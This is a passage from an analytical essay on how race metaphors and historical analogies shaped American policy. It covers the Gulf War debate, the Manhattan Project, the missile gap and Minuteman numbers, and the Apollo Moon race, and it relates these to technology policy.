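The best evidence against Khong comes from the Gulf crisis. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in January 1991 Congress debated whether to use force. Supporters compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler and warned against another Munich, while opponents warned of another Vietnam.

Spellman and Holyoak thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States "went to war over an analogy", but their data came from students rather than officials. Just after the Gulf War began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to match the other leaders and countries to those of the Second World War. Of the 42 whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with its wartime self, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The other eight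 mixed the two sets of matches. The United States entered the Second World War only after Japan attacked it, whereas Churchill opposed Hitler from early on, so people who accept the same precedent can still disagree about when to fight.

Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, found that ideology and party determined the choices members of Congress made on Iraq, and that members mostly used analogies to Munich and Vietnam to justify those choices afterwards.

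Both findings can be right, because they concern different people making different kinds of choice. Members of Congress had to vote for or against force, and most could decide based on their party or their general view of war. Johnson's advisers were choosing among several ways to fight. They couldn't decide whether to bomb gradually or all at once just by being Democrats or hawks, so a precedent could influence their choice more.

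Legislators may also rely less on precedents. Houghton cites Marijke Breuning's study of the Senate's 1950 debate on foreign aid, in which senators argued more from general rules than from past cases. Other research has found that the experts presidents appoint to national security posts are particularly likely to reason from past cases.

Taylor and Rourke's method could also miss the influence a precedent had decades earlier. Suppose a senator became a hawk in the 1940s because of Munich and voted for war in 1991 because he was a hawk. A statistical analysis would attribute his vote to ideology, although Munich had helped to form that ideology.

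If technology policy works in the same way, race language should affect how officials design a programme more than whether legislators support it. Race language could still help a programme pass by winning over the public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a historical analogy added 7.4 percentage points to the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy. But analogies did no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, so a president who couldn't mention Munich could probably have found another argument that worked as well.

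These participants were again members of the public. Experiments on serving politicians would be better evidence about officials, but they are much rarer. Blair and colleagues describe the effect of analogies on policymakers as contested, and cite Joshua Kertzer (2022), who found that elites and the public differ less than people commonly assume. That finding makes the public experiments a reasonable starting point for guessing how officials respond, but it doesn't show that one mention of a metaphor would sway a minister who has worked on the subject for years.

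### From invention to the courts

Technology policy also involves engineers, researchers and judges, who may act long before or after a cabinet meeting. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI gives examples of how metaphors could matter at each of its five stages:

| Stage | What a metaphor could affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Which projects attract engineers and investors | Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
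| Research on effects | Who studies a technology, and how | Comparing software code with legal texts drew in legal scholars |
| Regulatory agenda | Whether officials take up a problem | Campaigns that stressed gruesome injuries helped to get blinding lasers and landmines banned |
| Policy debate | Which hazards and rules people consider | People compared nanotechnology with asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
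| Legislatures and courts | Which existing law applies | American courts compared search engines with newspaper editorials |

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than others. The injuries from landmines were real, so the campaigns against them show the influence of vivid facts more than of metaphors. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have had less success with "killer robots", although that phrase is vivid too. Engineers who kept working on electric cars may have liked the phrase "computer on wheels" because they already believed in the cars.

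Maas also describes how the American military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This view supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. The metaphor plausibly shaped the institution, since a domain of conflict seems to need its own command. However, the armed forces also had an interest in a larger role, and they would have faced cyberattacks even without the metaphor.

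Comparisons can have their most direct effect in court, where judges often have to decide which existing category a new technology belongs to, and each category has its own rules. In the mid-2000s, American courts hearing censorship cases about search engines tended to treat search results like newspaper editorials. A newspaper is free to leave out views it dislikes, so this comparison favours the search company. A comparison with the telephone network, which has to carry everyone's calls, would favour the people whose websites the company had left out.

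Maas presents this as the metaphor affecting the law, and the courts did give the comparison as at least part of their reasoning. But he doesn't identify a ruling that would have gone the other way without it. Judges, like members of Congress, can reach a conclusion and then pick a comparison that supports it.

The same kind of choice arises with AI chatbots. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its developer may share some of that protection when the chatbot links to false information. If the chatbot creates its own content, the developer may be liable for what it produces. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases that could have clarified how far Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations, but it did not address the question.

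## The nuclear race with Germany and the missile gap

Within twenty years, the United States twice misjudged its position in an arms race. It hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had settled for a small research programme by 1942. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the gap turned out to favour the United States. People who think they are in a race want to know who is ahead. If they have nothing to count, they have to guess, and in wartime it is safer to assume that the enemy is close. Counting something, such as missiles, may lead them to stop asking how many they need.

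### Fear of a German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy, and by the spring of 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studied the bomb for lessons about AI and other new technologies, identifies fear of an unopposed German bomb as a key motive for both the American and British programmes (*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

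But fear alone did little to advance the American programme. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and for three years a badly run committee oversaw the work and spent about $15 million. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as the committee had.

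The British calculations and America's entry into the war in December 1941 explain the change of pace better than fear of a German bomb does. American scientists had felt that fear throughout, so it can't explain the change, but it does explain why Szilard and others first took the idea to a government.

Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June, and the work continued on a small scale, mainly towards a reactor. As Ord describes, German scientists had also measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a reactor material. They then depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. They came close to a working reactor only in early 1945, more than two years after the Americans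 had one.

The expensive part of the American programme therefore began after Germany had dropped out of the race. Better intelligence might have revealed this, but the Americans and British seem to have done very little spying on the German programme. Ord finds this surprising, since they cared enough about the programme to attack the heavy water plant. An American intelligence mission called Alsos began following the Allied armies in search of German nuclear scientists only late in the war. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of these scientists, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

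### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, resigned and sailed home on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, quotes him as saying that he doubted early on that his presence was justified but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. A shortcut is hard to rule out when nobody can see the rival's work, which helps explain how belief in a race can survive for years without evidence.

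Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that many others stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral qualms about the work.

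The war with Japan best explains why the government finished the bomb. The war was still going on, an invasion was likely to kill a great many people, and the bomb was cheap by wartime standards. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of the American war effort. Once the factories existed, officials had good reason to continue whatever Germany was doing.

Sunk costs may have mattered too. The project had spent more than half of its money by the end of 1944. In 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that "Congress would want to know what we had got for the money spent". Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb. But Byrnes was talking about using the bomb, not about the decision months earlier to keep building it. Finishing a project that is mostly paid for can also be sensible, because the remaining cost is smaller and the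 benefit is the same.

Some evidence suggests that the Manhattan Project was also aimed at the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If his recollection is accurate, the head of the project had another rival in mind eight months before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg. However, Rotblat published this some forty years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. Ord includes impressing the Soviets among the reasons for bombing Japan, but treats avoiding an invasion as the main one.

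The project continued after the discovery that its German rival didn't exist, so by late 1944 fear of Germany was no longer necessary to keep it going. That fear may have been necessary in 1939, and there is good evidence that it mattered then. Because the project was secret, the fear influenced it through what scientists and officials believed, not through a public slogan about a race.

### A forecast becomes a gap

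In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a similar rocket. The launches showed that Soviet engineers could build such missiles, but not how many they would build.

*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), a secret American intelligence estimate that the State Department later published, forecast 140–200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350–450 by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected 640 by mid-1963.

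The estimates behind the missile gap far exceeded the number of Soviet missiles anyone had seen. Intelligence agencies calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to attack American bases, then judged how large a force its leaders wanted and how quickly they would build it. Roswell Gilpatric, who became deputy secretary of defense in 1961, said in Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the gap came from estimates of Soviet goals and plans, not of actual capabilities.

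Analysts also assumed that Soviet planners thought as Americans did. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) argues that memories of Pearl Harbor made Americans quick to build bombers and missiles to close gaps that did not exist. Soviet planners were more concerned with war on their own continent and put more into shorter-range weapons. The memory of Pearl Harbor may therefore have made the missile gap easier to believe in, just as the Korean War made gradual escalation in Vietnam look sensible.

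The forecasts also matched the interests of the armed services. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had predicted in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 50 ICBMs by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. The CIA had predicted 150 and 400, and the Air Force 200 and 700. The Air Force would operate America's own ICBMs, so a forecast of a large Soviet force strengthened its case for funding. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Army and Navy wanted a smaller American missile force. Maxwell Taylor, a retired Army general who later advised Kennedy, thought a few hundred missiles would be enough, while the Navy preferred to rely on submarines. This pattern doesn't prove that anyone was lying, since officers who believe that missiles will decide the next war may sincerely expect the enemy to build many.

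The argument over numbers also obscured a reassuring judgment in the 1959 estimate. Most of the agencies thought that even 400–500 Soviet ICBMs in 1961, more than twice their forecast, would not give Moscow "decisive military superiority", because enough American weapons would survive to strike back. Only the Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed. The important question was whether American forces could survive an attack, which depended only partly on the number of Soviet missiles. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called counting ICBMs to measure a gap "a meaningless drill in arithmetic".

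### Kennedy's campaign and the satellite photographs

John F. Kennedy and other Democrats made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Voters could understand a gap more easily than the survival rate of bombers. The government had evidence against the gap in photographs from U-2 spy planes. But according to the National Park Service, it couldn't say so without exposing its intelligence methods, and Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent, didn't rebut the claim. Although the photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, a group of intelligence officers had concluded by April 1960 that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam.

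Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, made the missile gap his first task. He recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks he knew the gap favored the United States, the reverse of what people thought. The United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads, and the Soviet Union had about 300. When he told reporters this at a meeting he thought was off the record, they rushed to publish it. Republicans, perhaps jokingly, asked for the election to be rerun.

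The discovery was messier than McNamara's account suggests. The intelligence agencies made the sharpest cut to their estimate of Soviet missile strength only in September 1961, after satellites had photographed many of the suspected sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also published by the State Department, put current Soviet strength at 10–25 ICBM launchers. Even the low figure may have included launchers at the test range. The agencies thought Soviet leaders had decided to build few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

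The table compares the forecasts with later estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers. The figure for 1963 comes from another intelligence estimate published by the State Department.

| Date | Main forecast, 1959 | Air Force forecast, 1959 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September 1961) |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The main forecast of Soviet ICBM strength for 1961 was at least five times too high, and the one for 1963 was about three or four times too high. But the Soviet Union did have 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles in 1961, most of them within range of Europe. Soviet propaganda had also exaggerated the number of ICBMs, so American politicians were partly repeating what the Soviet Union wanted them to believe.

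On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric publicly described American nuclear superiority in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia. In a later interview, preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he connected the speech to the Berlin crisis and to talks with NATO allies.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

The government slowed its missile build-up after the gap disappeared but did not stop it, which suggests that the gap was not the main reason for building missiles. The main new ICBM was the Minuteman, and 600 were already on order when officials planned the 1963 budget in the autumn of 1961. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended having 900 in protected silos and 100 on mobile launchers by 1967, along with 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. It estimated that the Soviet Union then had 25–50 ICBM launchers. The United States eventually dropped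 the mobile version and built 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

McNamara had a military argument that didn't depend on a missile gap. He wanted the United States to be able to absorb a Soviet attack, hit back at Soviet bases and still have enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos and 300 on mobile launchers. McNamara calculated that, under mid-range assumptions for 1967, the force he proposed and the larger one the services wanted would each destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The larger force would do better against missile sites and airfields, but he didn't think that was worth an extra $10 billion.

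Parts of this argument still relied on guesses about a future Soviet force. McNamara's list of targets for 1967 included 400–1,100 hardened missile sites, although he acknowledged there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening their missiles. He also warned that a country could have three times as many ICBMs as its rival and still be unable to deter an attack if its own were easy to destroy. Yet he assured Kennedy that the United States had no intention of being "seriously out-numbered".

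Kennedy's advisers noticed that the calculations could justify a smaller force. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of them thought McNamara's proposals exceeded military needs, especially given the new intelligence. They asked whether 29 Polaris submarines threatening about 150 cities might be enough, rather than 41 threatening 200. They also expected trouble with the public, who seemed to believe that security required ever more missiles.

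Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled that political worry about the missile gap decided how many missiles the administration sought. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), he says he first favoured 200 missiles and then settled on 400 with a colleague, while McNamara arrived at 1,000. He recalls McNamara telling Kennedy that they would "get murdered" in Congress if they asked for fewer "after all the missile-gap talk", and says Kennedy accepted this.

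Wiesner was remembering a conversation from 25 years earlier, and McNamara might have used Congress as an excuse to overrule colleagues who wanted fewer missiles. But the 1961 memorandum records a similar worry about public opinion, which makes Wiesner's account more credible.

Desmond Ball's history, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), gives more weight to bargaining within the government. The missile programmes had begun under Eisenhower, and the Air Force at one stage wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara didn't want to confront both the services and a Congress already friendly to them. The compromise was 1,000 missiles, which had the advantage of being a round number. The number of submarines came from similar bargaining. A working group suggested 40–47, and McNamara chose 41, one above the minimum.

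By Wiesner's figures, talk of a missile gap accounts for at most 600 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the difference between his number and McNamara's. Its share was probably smaller, because the Air Force and its supporters in Congress would have wanted more missiles anyway. By the time satellites had shown that there was no gap, only the last 400 missiles were still undecided.

The build-up continued after the missile gap was disproved, but this is not reliable evidence that it had never depended on the gap claim, because not everyone who mattered accepted the correction at once. McNamara changed his mind in a few weeks. The voters and members of Congress whom Kennedy had helped to alarm took longer, and their expectations could still influence the size of the force after the officials choosing it knew the truth.

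### Were the superpowers racing?

Politicians used the missile gap to argue for more missiles. Critics of the build-up also used the race metaphor. They described an arms race in which new American missiles would only lead to new Soviet ones, and the nuclear freeze movement later took up this language. McNamara shared some of their worry. In 1961 he rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race.

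The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged this action-reaction account in 1974. He argued that after the missile gap, American officials had usually underestimated future Soviet deployments, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen. He would have expected neither from a country racing against an exaggerated threat. Colin Gray, in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), reports Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. Gray still thought it understandable that people believed in a race, since each superpower regarded the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programmes anxiously.

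The dispute has political consequences, because anyone who accepts the action-reaction account has a reason to blame American weapons for Soviet ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived Wohlstetter's argument because, it complained, critics use the account against almost every new American programme. A reply to Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books claimed that American experts had usually overestimated the Soviet threat and that pessimistic officials had treated worst cases as likely. The missile gap supports that claim, but the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s exceeded many American forecasts, which supports Wohlstetter.

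The Minuteman decision doesn't fit a simple action-reaction account, because the United States was preparing for a Soviet build-up that had barely begun, and bargaining in Washington helped set the number of missiles. The later Soviet build-up fits better, because it accelerated after the United States announced its plans and the Soviet Union backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the Soviets kept building after the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which copying alone wouldn't explain. By the early 1970s they had more ICBMs than the Americans, who were fitting several warheads to each missile and still had more warheads.

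## How the space race set a goal and limited cooperation

Sputnik frightened American strategists because of the rocket that carried it, but it also started a contest for prestige. Prestige depends on what onlookers believe, so leaders' descriptions may matter more in such a contest than in one over missiles. Eisenhower and Kennedy faced the same rival in space less than four years apart, but Eisenhower refused to treat space as a race. Kennedy, after some hesitation, entered one and set a Moon landing as the goal.

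### Eisenhower's restraint

Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, alarmed the public more than it alarmed Eisenhower. He told reporters five days later that the satellite had not added to his worries about national security. He already had secret U-2 photographs, and he wanted spy satellites too. A Soviet satellite that crossed other countries without protest made it easier for American ones to do the same. He had also put missiles ahead of space before Sputnik. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes that his advisers set up the first civilian satellite programme on condition that it did not affect missile work.

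Sputnik still changed policy. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly $1 billion into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The House had voted down federal money for school buildings in 1956 and 1957, so Sputnik and the word "defense" in the new law's title probably helped it pass. But supporters of federal aid had wanted something similar for years, and the shock gave them a chance to get it. Americans still call a rival's surprise success a "Sputnik moment", as some did in 2025 after DeepSeek released its reasoning model.

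None of this committed the United States to reaching any goal before the Soviet Union. A NASA planning group concluded by mid-1959 that astronauts should go to the Moon after the first flights into orbit, but *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans* describes that goal as controversial within the administration. In late 1960 Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a landing would cost $26–38 billion, and he declined to approve one. His NASA chief, Keith Glennan, also disliked rushing. In a diary available from NASA (2023), Glennan recalls deciding in 1963 to say he was concerned about the "crash" nature of the Moon programme, though the landing itself thrilled him.

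Comparing Eisenhower and Kennedy is useful but imperfect. Kennedy attacked Eisenhower's record on space during the 1960 campaign because his advisers thought Nixon was vulnerable on it. Yet when NASA asked for more money early in 1961, Kennedy funded a bigger rocket but gave little extra to Apollo, then a plan to fly around the Moon. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs.

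Eisenhower had not agreed to pay for a Moon landing after a Soviet triumph, and talk of a race alone had not persuaded Kennedy to pay for one. The decision seems to have required both a humiliation and a president inclined to see it as falling behind.

### Choosing a race the United States could win

In *Memorandum for Vice President* (20 April 1961), Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon or a crewed landing and return. He also asked whether any other programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". His other questions were about cost, rockets and effort, including whether people were working 24 hours a day. He did not ask what the country would learn from them. The next day he told reporters that the United States should go to the Moon if it could get there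 before the Russians, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

Two engineers went through his options one by one. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, did so in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, and Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's main rocket centre, did so in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961).

| Project | Dryden | Von Braun |
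|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in space | No chance | Not a good chance |
| Landing instruments on the Moon | The Soviets could do it now | A "sporting chance" |
| Crew around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | A "sporting chance" in 1965–66, but the Soviets might send one man sooner by cutting safety |
| Crew on the Moon and back | A chance, in 1967 | An "excellent chance", in 1967–68 |

The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race, so it chose a goal that would take longer to reach. The Soviets already had a rocket powerful enough for the easier projects, but a crewed Moon landing, the hardest project, needed one about ten times as powerful. The United States did not have such a rocket, and the Soviet Union probably didn't either. The Soviet head start therefore counted for less, and the United States had better odds of being first than it did with the easier projects.

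A project also had to be dramatic. In *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), Johnson pointed out that the United States already led in communications, weather and navigation satellites, which could be working fairly soon and would be useful to other countries. Dryden also wanted to exploit the lead in communications satellites, but conceded that they were less dramatic than human spaceflight. Kennedy asked Congress for $125 million for communications and weather satellites that May, but he made the Moon landing the national goal.

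The result was a single showpiece goal with a deadline. The technology required neither, but the race metaphor explains both well. Dryden estimated that NASA's existing plan, which put the landing between 1970 and 1975, would cost $22.3 billion over ten years, and that a landing in 1967 would raise the ten-year cost to $33.7 billion. Much of the difference came from paying for the work sooner, so not all of it was extra cost.

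NASA had been planning lunar missions for years before 1961, according to Logsdon, a historian of American space policy, and had produced cautious and eventually more realistic estimates of the time and money needed. Kennedy, looking for a race the country could win, turned one of the agency's long-term plans into a national priority with a deadline.

Even if Kennedy wanted prestige, that doesn't by itself show that he would have chosen the Moon had nobody spoken of a race, since a dozen useful satellites might have brought prestige too. To prefer the Moon, he had to believe that onlookers would judge the two countries by who got somewhere first. Johnson told him that other countries would align themselves with whichever power they expected to be "the winner in the long run". If Johnson was right, being first mattered, and "race" was a fair description of the contest.

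On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He spoke of the race in milder terms in public than in private. "But this is not merely a race," he said in the speech, which NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reprints, and he would not promise that the United States would be first. This suggests that the race was a real reason for his decision. If it had been only a public excuse, he would probably have emphasized it more in the speech than in the memos.

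Gagarin's flight also made it harder to argue against sending people into space at all. On 26 April a scientist wrote in *Memo to File* (1961) that he and his colleagues had missed their chance to take a "forthright position" before the flight. They still believed that putting a man in space was relatively insignificant, but he thought it would now be very difficult to press that view.

### "In a sense a race"

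The best evidence of Kennedy's motives is a recording of a White House meeting on 21 November 1962. NASA had to decide whether to seek about $400 million more that year, which might bring the landing forward from October 1967 to May 1967. Kennedy asked James Webb, the head of NASA, whether the Moon landing was the agency's top priority. Webb said it was only one of the top priorities.

Kennedy disagreed. "This is, whether we like it or not, in a sense a race," he said, according to Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*. He said that weather satellites, communications and research unrelated to the landing could all wait six or nine months, and that everything NASA did should be tied to reaching the Moon ahead of the Russians.

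Webb asked why they couldn't aim for "preeminence in space" instead. Kennedy replied that the government had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it. By his count, the United States had launched two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union. NASA printed a "Box Score" of launches by the two countries, according to JFK Library's *James E. Webb's Career*. But the Soviets had the bigger rocket. Kennedy compared American space science to a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford that led the world, which he called "wonderful" even though "nobody knows anything about it."

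Politicians had turned the missile gap into an issue by counting missiles. In the space race, a similar count favoured the United States but didn't help the president. He wanted a measure that people everywhere would notice, and the Moon landing was one.

Kennedy also said, "I'm not that interested in space." Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* interprets this as mainly about space science, which fits the argument he was having with Webb. But Kennedy then said that the only justification for spending so much so quickly was the hope of beating the Soviets after starting behind. Otherwise, he said, he would have spread the money over five or ten years. He complained that the government was spending $7 million on desalination and $7 billion on space.

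Kennedy had no public to persuade in that room. He controlled the tape recorder, so he may have had historians in mind, but he is unlikely to have chosen those words to impress them.

The race had less influence on the decision about the extra $400 million. Kennedy was willing to pay to win, but Webb doubted that the money would save much time, and Kennedy never asked Congress for it. NASA's historians think Webb was right, because the lunar lander took until 1969 to build and its problems were technical.

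Kennedy also had no solid evidence that the Soviet Union was racing to the Moon. The two countries were certainly competing for prestige in space, but the Soviet Union, as NASA notes, had not yet committed itself to landing a person on the Moon. It did so only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech.

### The offer of a joint landing

Kennedy used the language of a race, but he also proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He suggested this to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy made the offer publicly at the United Nations and asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition.

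By then Kennedy had several reasons to share the project. Relations had improved since the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries had just signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal* also cites rising costs and his second thoughts. In a conversation with Webb that month, which JFK Library (2011) released, Kennedy worried that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt".

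The House of Representatives reacted on 10 October by voting 125–110 to ban a joint landing with any communist country, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Presides at NASA Ceremony*. Chicago Tribune (1963) reported the same limit. Congress then changed the wording. Its *Public Law 88-215* (1963) barred NASA from spending that year's money on a crewed lunar landing carried out jointly with "any other country without consent of the Congress".

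The final text was broader than the House version because it also covered allies, but weaker because Congress could agree to a joint landing. It did not affect other kinds of cooperation in space. Congress repeated the restriction for the following year in *Public Law 88-507* (1964).

Distrust of the Soviet Union explains the House vote at least as well as the race does. House members excluded every communist country, though most had no space programme and so were not rivals in the race. That same day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963), the House cut NASA's request by $612 million, or about 11%, which suggests that members were not desperate to win. The final wording, which referred to "any other country", fits a wish to win alone somewhat better. The need for consent suggests that Congress also wanted control over a costly change of plan.

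In late October 1963, Khrushchev indicated that his country was not racing to the Moon. The Press's *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen* (1963) reports that Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat on the House space committee, feared this would hurt the American programme and suspected Khrushchev of trying to make Americans "drop our guard". Teague's fear for the programme shows how much its support in Congress depended on having an opponent, while his suspicion was ordinary Cold War distrust.

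Kennedy said the United States would go on regardless. The Crimson argued that Congress was cutting the budget partly because the administration could no longer explain whom the country was racing or why. The offer to cooperate may have added to the confusion, since it is hard to ask for money to beat a country while offering to work with it.

The restriction probably prevented nothing, because Khrushchev had not accepted Kennedy's offer and Kennedy was dead by the time the restriction became law. Johnson said in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act* (1963) that it would have "no practical effect", because there was no chance of a joint landing that fiscal year. He still objected that it might make other countries doubt America's willingness to cooperate.

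### Agreements made during the race

The superpowers cooperated in space while they competed. In 1962 they agreed to exchange weather satellite data and jointly map the Earth's magnetic field. On 17 October 1963, a week after the House vote, both supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

The Outer Space Treaty made that commitment binding. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in January 1967, and it took effect that October, while both superpowers were building Moon rockets. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon, forbids countries from claiming the Moon as territory and requires them to help astronauts in distress.

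Two countries in an acknowledged race thus agreed on rules before either had won, which counts against the view that race language rules out cooperation. But both countries gave up little by agreeing. Weapons in orbit had few military advantages over missiles on the ground, and nothing in the treaty slowed either country's lunar programme. The ban on territorial claims even made losing the race less dangerous.

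A joint Moon landing would have ended the contest that justified Apollo's budget, and engineers would have had to show their rockets to a rival that could use similar ones as missiles. American and Soviet crews first docked in orbit in 1975, six years after the Moon landing. The end of the race may have made this cooperation easier, but relations between the two governments had also improved.

### Support before and after the landing

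Polls from the 1960s do not show that race language won Apollo lasting majority support. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), the Smithsonian historian Roger Launius used polling to challenge the belief that Americans enthusiastically backed the programme. Support for lunar exploration passed 50% only in October 1965, according to *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*. The historian Erik Conway, quoted in Isegoria's *A Resolute Nation*, instead places the only majority in the months around the 1969 landing. The two accounts may rely on different poll questions, but in both, majority support was rare and brief.

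Competition with the Soviet Union was not especially persuasive either. In a 1964 Gallup poll, only 26% wanted the country to "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon. Some of the others may have favoured a slower programme. But in a 1967 Harris poll cited by HuffPost, 46% opposed the landing project and 43% favoured it. In 1965, 57% had said that the money would be better spent on removing salt from water, a comparison Kennedy himself had made.

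Apollo therefore went ahead without steady majority support. *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (Cowing, 2018) quotes a later abstract in which Launius concludes that public support mattered less to NASA than most people had asserted, and that a small base of supporters advanced its work. The race influenced policy mainly by persuading a president and enough of Congress.

Their support might still have depended on the finish line. If it did, NASA's budget should have fallen only after the landing in July 1969.

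| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966, so winning the race to the moon in 1969 can't explain why it began to fall. About three-fifths of the fall between 1966 and 1975 had happened by the end of June 1969, three weeks before the landing. By the late 1960s, NASA had paid for most of the development of its rockets and launch sites, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money.

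The end of the race may explain why space spending did not recover. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings, and President Nixon did not take up proposals for a lunar base and an expedition to Mars. Kennedy had justified the pace of Apollo by the need to beat the Soviets, and that argument could not justify going back. Later programmes that copied Apollo's deadline and single goal risked losing their justification in the same way. But Nixon also wanted to limit spending generally, so the budget figures alone can't show how much the end of the race mattered.

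Public opinion of Apollo, by contrast, improved once people no longer had to pay for it. Just after the landing, 53% of Americans thought it had been worth the cost. Support for space spending was low during the 1970s, but since the 1980s majorities have said that the Moon landing was worth it. In April 2026, just after NASA launched astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, 62% said in an Ipsos poll that the benefits of sending people into space justified the cost, as Edwards-Levy reports in *Would you go to the moon?*.

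## Copying the Manhattan Project and Apollo in cancer, energy and vaccine policy

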